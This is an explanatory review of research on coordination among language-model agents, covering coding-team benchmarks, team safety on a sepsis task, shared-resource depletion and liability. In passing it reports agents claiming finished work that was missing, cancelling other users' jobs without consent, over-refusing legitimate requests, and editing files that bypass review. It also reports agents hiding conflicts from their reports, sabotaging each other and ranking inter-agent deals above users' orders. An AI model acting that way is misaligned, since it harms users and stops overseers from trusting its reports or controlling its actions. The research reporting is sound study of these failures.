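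In the first version of their paper, Hasan and BusiReddyGari concluded that language models struggle to coordinate simultaneously. In the revised version, they attribute the failure to the protocol around the models. Adding one paragraph to the prompt removed Gemini's deadlocks, which supports this explanation. But the choice of model matters too, because under the same protocol the deadlock rate ranged from 25 percent for GPT-5.2 to 90 percent for Gemini. Zero deadlocks in 20 runs is also weak evidence of safety, since the true rate could be as high as 16 percent.

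### Two programmers who cannot see each other's work

A shared codebase raises a similar problem, although the agents work in parallel rather than in synchronized steps. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave two copies of a model one feature each to add to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time, but could not see each other's changes. A program then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features, and the pair succeeded only if every test passed.

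The benchmark has 652 such tasks, drawn from 12 open-source projects. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and people had checked that each pair could coexist. But they usually affect overlapping code, so two correct solutions can break each other. For comparison, a single agent built both features alone:

| Model | Tasks one agent completed | Tasks two agents completed | Drop |
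|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Two agents completed 46 percent fewer tasks in total than one did across the five models. Khatua and colleagues put this drop at anywhere from 30 to about 50 percent in different parts of the paper.

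The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating, but messages did not significantly improve the success rate of any model. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on about 28 percent of tasks with or without them. Messages reduced conflicts in which both agents edited the same lines. Pairs that shared a plan in their first message had such conflicts 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the others. Agents that agreed on who would edit which lines could still write incompatible code. One pair divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

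Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts by hand and sorted them by cause:

- **Expectation (42 percent):** An agent had been told what its partner was doing but acted as if that work did not exist. For example, two agents described their planned changes to the same settings, and one then wrote its code as though the other's would not be there.
- **Commitment (32 percent):** An agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it finished, but the merged code did not contain it.
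- **Communication (26 percent):** The agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

Broken commitments are hard to detect when neither agent can inspect the other's work. A TCAS II unit can at least track whether the other aircraft is moving in the promised direction. Khatua and colleagues suggest that coding agents exchange details that their partners can check, such as the exact form of a function that both will use.

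Success on 46 tasks fell as groups grew, from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for several embodied agents, found a smaller decline, from 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four. In DPBench, larger groups did better, because one philosopher who acts differently can keep the whole table from deadlocking. A program is more fragile, since any incompatible change can break it.

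### Giving one agent the job of combining the work

The CooperBench project (2026) later tested pairs of agents using the newer GPT-5.5, with one agent in each pair as the lead. The lead built its own feature, then merged its partner's work and tested the result. The two agents also shared a task list and a folder. These teams completed 61 percent of tasks, compared with 56 percent for a single agent and 51 percent for pairs without a lead that could fetch each other's code.

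The comparison does not show that the lead caused the gain, because no test used the same tools without a lead. On a sample of 50 tasks, the full team completed 31. It completed 15 of 46 without the shared folder and 20 of 48 without the task list, even though it kept the lead in both cases. Having a lead also had drawbacks. The lead typically worked for two minutes after its partner had finished, and most of the team's failures came from merged code that would not run.

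ProKil (2026) also credits shared code more than organisation in *docs*, a note in the project's code repository. On the same 50 tasks, equals who could only exchange messages completed 13, a single agent completed 24, and equals who shared code completed 28. The messaging-only pairs completed 46 percent fewer tasks than the single agent, the same drop as in the original study, even though the model was newer. But results from such small samples vary a good deal. In the project's other report on these tasks, the order was reversed, with the single agent completing 27 and the equals who shared code completing 25.

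Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, obtained good results without a fixed lead. In their system, agents propose working rules after repeated problems, and the software enforces the rules that the group adopts. One such rule might require a second agent to review any change to a shared interface. After excluding 183 benchmark tasks as broken, they report these results for the remaining 469:

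| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary equals | 277 (59%) |
| Lead and member | 349 (74%) |
| Relic, with no fixed lead | 371 (79%) |

This counts against the idea that a team needs a leader, but not against assigning responsibilities, which Relic's rules do. The comparison is also loose because the systems did not all use the same model. On 47 tasks where they did, Relic completed 28, a single agent 26 and ordinary equals 13. Relic's lead over ordinary equals is substantial, but the gap between it and the single agent is too small to mean much.

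Du and colleagues also tested whether new agents could use rules that earlier agents had adopted. On a separate set of software tasks, the new agents produced correct behaviour 25.4 percent of the time without the rules, 34.6 percent when they could read them and 41.2 percent when the software also enforced them. Agents that could read the rules did not always act on them.

### Who checks the whole system

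A team can also fail because nobody takes responsibility for the combined result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), using tasks from an earlier paper, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). That paper found that teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less safely.

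In the main experiment, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The team could not meet both goals, so the question was which one it would sacrifice. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent goal, at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

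With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two other Claude models.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team. One was to name a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Another was for the manager to write a safety specification and share it with everyone before dividing the work. They repeated the experiment with a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. The table gives the average improvement in the safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points:

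| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the lead with the specification was the most reliable approach. Group chat greatly helped Mythos Preview on the sepsis task but had no effect on Opus 4.6. The lead alone was also unreliable, as it made no difference for Opus 4.1 on the sepsis task and lowered that model's safety score by 5.6 points on the news task.

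The lead seems to have worked by ensuring that someone tested the finished system and fixed what was wrong. Programmers in an ordinary team often kept to their own parts even after seeing harmful results. Differences in testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16 percent on the news task, which was not statistically significant. The specification did not lead to more testing. Srinivasan and colleagues think it instead made the programmers more cautious in their own parts.

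### Are assigned roles better than discussion?

The sepsis results are the best evidence that they are, but a role helps only if it comes with the right powers. Srinivasan and colleagues also assigned reviewers who had to approve each programmer's work, but this did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager did not help either. The successful lead could both examine the whole system and repair it.

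In DPBench, three rounds of discussion before acting prevented deadlock as well as the odd-even rule did, but needed four to five times as many model calls. Single messages failed there because they came too late, while CooperBench's agents often made plans that were too vague or failed to follow the plans they made. These are faults in particular kinds of discussion, so they do not show that roles will always work better than discussion.

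Many comparisons also give the organised team more information. CooperBench's lead agent could see and test both agents' code, while agents in the messaging-only pairs could see only their own. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to remove this problem by giving five arrangements of the same model the same tools and information. On 100 forecasting questions, no two arrangements differed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Forecasting does not require complementary actions, so the result is weak evidence about deadlock, but it suggests that when agents have the same information, organisation matters less than other comparisons make it seem.

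DPBench, the original CooperBench study and *Aligning AI Teams* all tested groups of copies of a single model, which limits all these conclusions. Copies are probably the worst case when agents must make different choices, because they tend to reason the same way. A table with four models that prefer the right fork and one that prefers the left would avoid deadlock without coordinating.

Copies may instead be the easiest case for discussion and written rules, because they are likely to interpret the same words in the same way. The Hanabi agents described earlier played almost perfectly with partners trained by their own method and badly with others. Chirra and colleagues also found that weaker models wrote programs that coordinated less well, so a rule that works for copies of a strong model may fail when one member of the group is weaker. *Aligning AI Teams* tested only Anthropic's models,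 and all its agents had the same goals, whereas agents with different owners may have different ones.

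## Language-model agents acting for different principals

When each agent serves its own user, a group can do badly because its members' interests conflict, or because they miss an outcome they would all have preferred. Better messages and clearer roles mainly help with the second problem.

### One agent for each user, or one for all

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving several users who share something scarce. In one, a single agent, the coordinator, received every user's request. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The 77 scenarios covered four simulated settings:

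- Between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget that is too small for all of them.
- Four programmers each want a repair added to shared software before a deadline, but there is not enough time to test every repair.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. Each urgent booking displaces a routine patient, who then needs a new appointment.
- Between 4 and 16 people share a food order or a travel booking, and one of them makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

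The table gives the results for two models in the first three settings. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the third shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
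| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the specific request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The reasons differed between settings. In one of the computing scenarios, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that a model produces, but the budget was 100 million. Some jobs had to be dropped, and the separate agents often left that decision to one another. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

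GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score well even when an agent has cancelled another user's work.

The group orders failed because of timing. The user's request reached the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 percent of runs, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. DPBench's single messages failed similarly, because they arrived after the sender had acted. At the clinic, many agents had the facts but would not give a routine patient's slot to an urgent patient, and instead offered the urgent patient a later date or a place on a waiting list.

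Each fault had a different remedy. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, which improved results at every group size. For the software release, telling Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority was enough. At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the success rate to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5, above the coordinator's ordinary scores.

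For the group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts with software that blocked the purchase until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73.1 percent of reruns, compared with 45.5 percent of reruns without any change. Letting only a lead agent place the order raised the rate only slightly, to 47.4 percent.

Most of the loss looks like a coordination failure, although the users' interests did partly conflict because there was not enough for everyone. Idle agents and unread messages benefited nobody, and the remedies worked without changing what any user wanted. The main exception is the agents that cancelled other users' jobs.

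### What a shared agent costs its users

A coordinator can weigh every request against the others, but its users must trust it with their private information and accept its priorities. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in this role, with simulated users who had different ranks and access rights.

Conflicting instructions made the models less accurate, even though the rules specified whose instruction should prevail. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2 percent of the time when users agreed and 86.8 percent when they did not. For Qwen3.5-397B, the figure fell from 92.4 to 82.0 percent.

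In one task, the agent guarded confidential records while some users tried to obtain them, for example by falsely claiming authorisation. Privacy weakened over time, with Claude Sonnet 5's score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness to people who were entitled to the information, because it refused too much. GLM-5.3 scored above 92 on both, so this trade-off is not fixed. GLM-5.3 was also the best model at scheduling meetings, but it found a time that suited everyone in only 80.1 percent of cases, and larger groups made scheduling harder.

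Separate agents avoid part of the privacy problem, because an agent cannot reveal what it never received. Paliskara and colleagues did not score whether the coordinator kept users' information apart, so their comparison leaves out this privacy risk.

Within one company, a shared agent seems the better choice for dividing a budget, since the company can set priorities and access rules for everyone. Two companies would first have to agree on who owns the agent and what it may see, and they have no common superior to settle this, so most companies will probably send their own agents.

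### Draining a shared reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would preserve a shared resource that they would need again. Four copies of a model played electricity customers who produced a surplus by day and needed power at night. Each had to keep its own supply running for as long as possible. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken, but they were warned that heavy use could reduce the shared reserve's future capacity.

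The reserve refilled each day according to this formula:

Refill = rate × reserve × (1 − reserve ÷ capacity)

The refill is largest when the reserve is half full. With a capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours and a rate of 0.611, the lowest in the main experiment, the largest refill is 9.17 kilowatt-hours. After using their own power, the four customers still needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night, 1.83 more than that. If they took the full 11 anyway, the reserve shrank and refilled more slowly. When the reserve is down to 15 kilowatt-hours, the refill is only 6.9, and the shortfall has more than doubled.

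The customers could have prevented this if each had switched off 0.46 of the 10 kilowatt-hours they used a night, which would have kept the reserve half full. The researchers' scoring penalizes a kilowatt-hour switched off half as much as one bought from the grid, so the penalty for each customer would have been 0.23 a night. A customer who has to buy the missing 2.75 kilowatt-hours after the reserve runs dry gets a penalty of 2.75 a night, twelve times as much.

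At this refill rate, the agents still almost emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. This happened on average between rounds 14 and 20 of 24, depending on the model. When the refill could cover the demand, they left it well stocked.

To test whether selfishness had led the language models to drain the reserve, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what ideal decision-makers would do in two cases. In the first, a single decision-maker maximised the whole group's electricity service. In the second, four customers each maximised only their own. The reserve was preserved in both cases when service ten rounds ahead counted about 60 percent as much as service now. When it counted only 35 percent as much, the selfish customers drained the reserve much as the language models had.

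Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the result, because far-sighted selfish customers would have held back. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call it a coordination failure, but they acknowledge that poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refilled would produce the same result. More reasoning helped only one of the three models, Gemini, whose reserve then averaged about 10 percent below the most productive level instead of 46 percent.

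*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents sometimes take too little rather than too much, so a general instruction to be more careful could make some groups perform worse.

### Favours that bypass review

Agents can also cause harm by cooperating too readily. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), two agents worked on separate tasks in the same software. Each owned some of the files and had to ask a reviewer for changes to any others. After two tasks, the reviewer stopped responding.

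Suppose Alice's task needs a change to Bob's file. Bob has permission to edit it, but doing so for Alice bypasses the review. The agents were neither told to help each other nor rewarded for it, but in 58.8 percent of runs at least one owner made such an edit. For about half of these edits, nobody had asked the owner directly, and the owner had only seen the message to the reviewer.

In some tasks, the obvious change would break software belonging to an absent team, but a safe alternative existed. On these tasks, 43.7 percent of favours caused this damage. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe alternative, but the other three models caused damage in 25 to 75 percent of their favours.

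The two agents coordinated successfully and their interests did not conflict, but their change harmed a team that took no part in the exchange. A safe change would have suited everyone, so the harm came less from a conflict of interests than from the agents not knowing who else depended on the file, a problem the reviewer was supposed to catch.

Choudhury and colleagues tried several rules with GPT-6-Luna. When they told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, favours fell from 86 to 61 percent of tasks, and the harmful share stayed the same. The owners still saw the requests in a shared channel and acted on them. Telling agents to edit only what their own tasks required ended the favours, but then none of the agents that needed a change finished their tasks.

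A milder remedy was to report afterwards which edit had broken the other team's software. This cut the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9 to 20.7 percent without making favours less common. The strict rule is better where damage is hard to reverse, but it needs a reviewer who can be reached.

### Two repairs that cancel each other

Suppose a retailer and a courier keep their parcel records in a shared database. The retailer's software enters weights in kilograms, and the courier's reads them as kilograms. After an update, the retailer's software starts entering pounds. A 10-kilogram parcel appears as "22", and the courier charges for 22 kilograms.

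Each company has an agent that watches for faults, and both notice this one. The retailer's agent can go back to entering kilograms, or the courier's agent can start reading pounds. The table shows the weight on the courier's bill:

| | Courier keeps reading kilograms | Courier switches to pounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer keeps entering pounds** | 22 kg | 10 kg |
| **Retailer switches to kilograms** | 10 kg | 4.5 kg |

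Either repair alone would fix the error, but both together create a new one. If both agents then see that the weight is still wrong and switch back, the bill returns to 22 kilograms. They could repeat this indefinitely, like the two robots that kept swerving back into each other's path. Both companies want the correct weight and neither cares much who makes the change, so this is almost purely a coordination problem.

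Three recent tests contain parts of this situation. *InfraBench* (2026) includes a task based on a real incident at a computing centre, in which a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a shared registry. Some agents repaired the mismatch but cut off another system in the process.

In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that needed something already in use, such as a meeting room or a graphics processor. In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent finished its task and the existing task failed. Instructing agents to leave existing tasks alone made this outcome less common but did not eliminate it. In almost a third of the successful takeovers, the final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. One agent, for example, cancelled a team's regular meeting to free the room and reported only that it had made the booking. If the courier's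 agent reported its work this way, the retailer would not even learn that there had been a second repair.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the closest case. Three copies of a model, unaware of one another, were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With two older models, most runs either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end at all.

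That conflict was real, because the program could not be in three languages at once. But the agents made it worse by mistaking contradictory orders for hostility. The retailer's and courier's agents could make the same mistake even if there were no real conflict between them.

### Identity and a shared vocabulary

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes ways to govern agents from different organisations, including an identity system that links each agent to a principal whom others can verify. The retailer's agent could then confirm that the second change came from the courier's authorised agent, not an intruder, and identify whom to contact.

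Identity could also break the tie, as a transponder address does for two aircraft, but only if the companies had agreed beforehand which of them makes the repair.

Some identity systems are already in service. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched one in Australia in January 2026 that lets the shop and the banks recognise when an agent makes a purchase. It was built for payments and has not shown that agents with verified identities coordinate better.

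A shared vocabulary would have helped earlier. If the companies had agreed that "weight" always means kilograms and the database had rejected anything else, the update would have failed visibly instead of producing wrong bills. Reid and colleagues warn that a common format is not enough, because two organisations can use the same field name for different things.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different principals and held private information. Whether an agent contacted another depended mostly on whether its task named the other as holding something it needed. No agent went back to a source to check another's factual claim. A fact could appear in the conversation without reaching either side's records.

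If the courier's agent wrote "we now read pounds", the retailer's agent would therefore probably believe it, even if the change had failed. A simple check would be to enter a test parcel of known weight and compare both companies' records. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the protocol has to perform such checks because the agents don't run them unprompted. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations test their agents together before deployment, which could reveal two automatic repairs that cancel each other out.

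### Promises, and the orders that break them

The agents could instead agree that one will make the repair while the other holds off. But if both offer at the same moment, they still have to decide which one will do it. A lock in the shared database would solve this. The first agent to request the lock could change how the companies record weights, and the database would refuse the other agent's request. The lock should expire after perhaps ten minutes, in case the agent holding it crashes.

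Reid and colleagues propose stronger commitments, such as smart contracts (programs that carry out agreed terms automatically). They also suggest cancellation periods for valuable deals. These recommendations don't come from trials. The best evidence for enforcing a step in software comes from Paliskara and colleagues, whose system worked much better when it blocked purchases while messages were unread than in a rerun without the block.

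*CoopEval* (2026) tested another option, reputation, on language-model agents in four social dilemmas. The agents met new partners each round and could see how those partners had behaved before. Reputation makes most sense when an agent can gain by cheating. A record of past honesty would do little to help the retailer and the courier, who both want the right weight but do not know which of them should act.

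A promise between agents may also conflict with a later order from a human. Suppose the retailer's agent has agreed not to change units while the courier switches to pounds, and then the retailer's manager, unaware of this, orders the agent to switch to kilograms immediately. Obeying would produce the 4.5-kilogram error, but refusing would put an agreement between two programs above an order from the person the agent works for.

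In several runs, Anthropic observed Mythos 5 agents putting their agreement with each other ahead of their users' instructions. The agents settled the dispute over the program with a performance contest, and the losers abandoned their instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest. The agent that proposed it had also looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own version.

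In aviation, the coordinated advisory overrides a controller's order, but the authorities made that rule in advance for both crews, who have only seconds to act. A retailer can usually wait a few minutes, so it is probably better here for the human's order to prevail after the agent has told the other side that the agreement is over. If the courier is halfway through its change, the agent should tell the manager and ask whether the order still stands. Neither Anthropic nor Reid and colleagues tested a precedence rule.

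An agent that follows instructions may still not receive a new one in time. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchase in which a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. It should have checked again just before committing, before the other side had relied on its promise.

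### Who pays for the damage

Suppose the courier loads a van with 100 parcels of 10 kilograms each while the software is still recording each one as 4.5 kilograms. The software records a total of 450 kilograms instead of 1,000, and the overloaded van injures a pedestrian. A contract between the companies can divide the cost between them, but the pedestrian is not a party to it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has left open how such a contract would interact with the law of negligence when several AI agents are involved.

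Blame is hard to assign because each repair would have been correct without the other. Assigning it first requires a record of what happened. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which each organisation signs the entries for its own agents and any alteration can be detected. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use logs of the exchanges between people and agents to find where an agent departed from its authorised task, and applies this method to four cases based on real incidents. The method would not settle who is to blame here, because both agents did what their companies had authorised.

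Liability could also extend beyond the two companies. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how developers might be liable for a defectively designed agent, but notes that the law has no established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews a proposal to recognise several principals, such as the developer and the company using the agent, and hold them jointly liable. The pedestrian would then not have to prove which repair came second.

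*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a platform's operator makes a safety decision when it lets agents interact without restrictions, and should owe a duty of care for it. This fits the example well because the database operator could have prevented the clash with a lock, while neither company could foresee the other's repair.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and argues that tracing an agent to a human is not enough, because that person may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. It proposes that the law hold agents themselves accountable, which requires identifying agents whose goals stay stable over time. The retailer and the courier are both easy to find and sue, so holding the agents themselves accountable is unnecessary in their case. None of these liability proposals has been put into practice, so the pedestrian's claim would depend on how a court applied laws written for people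 and companies.
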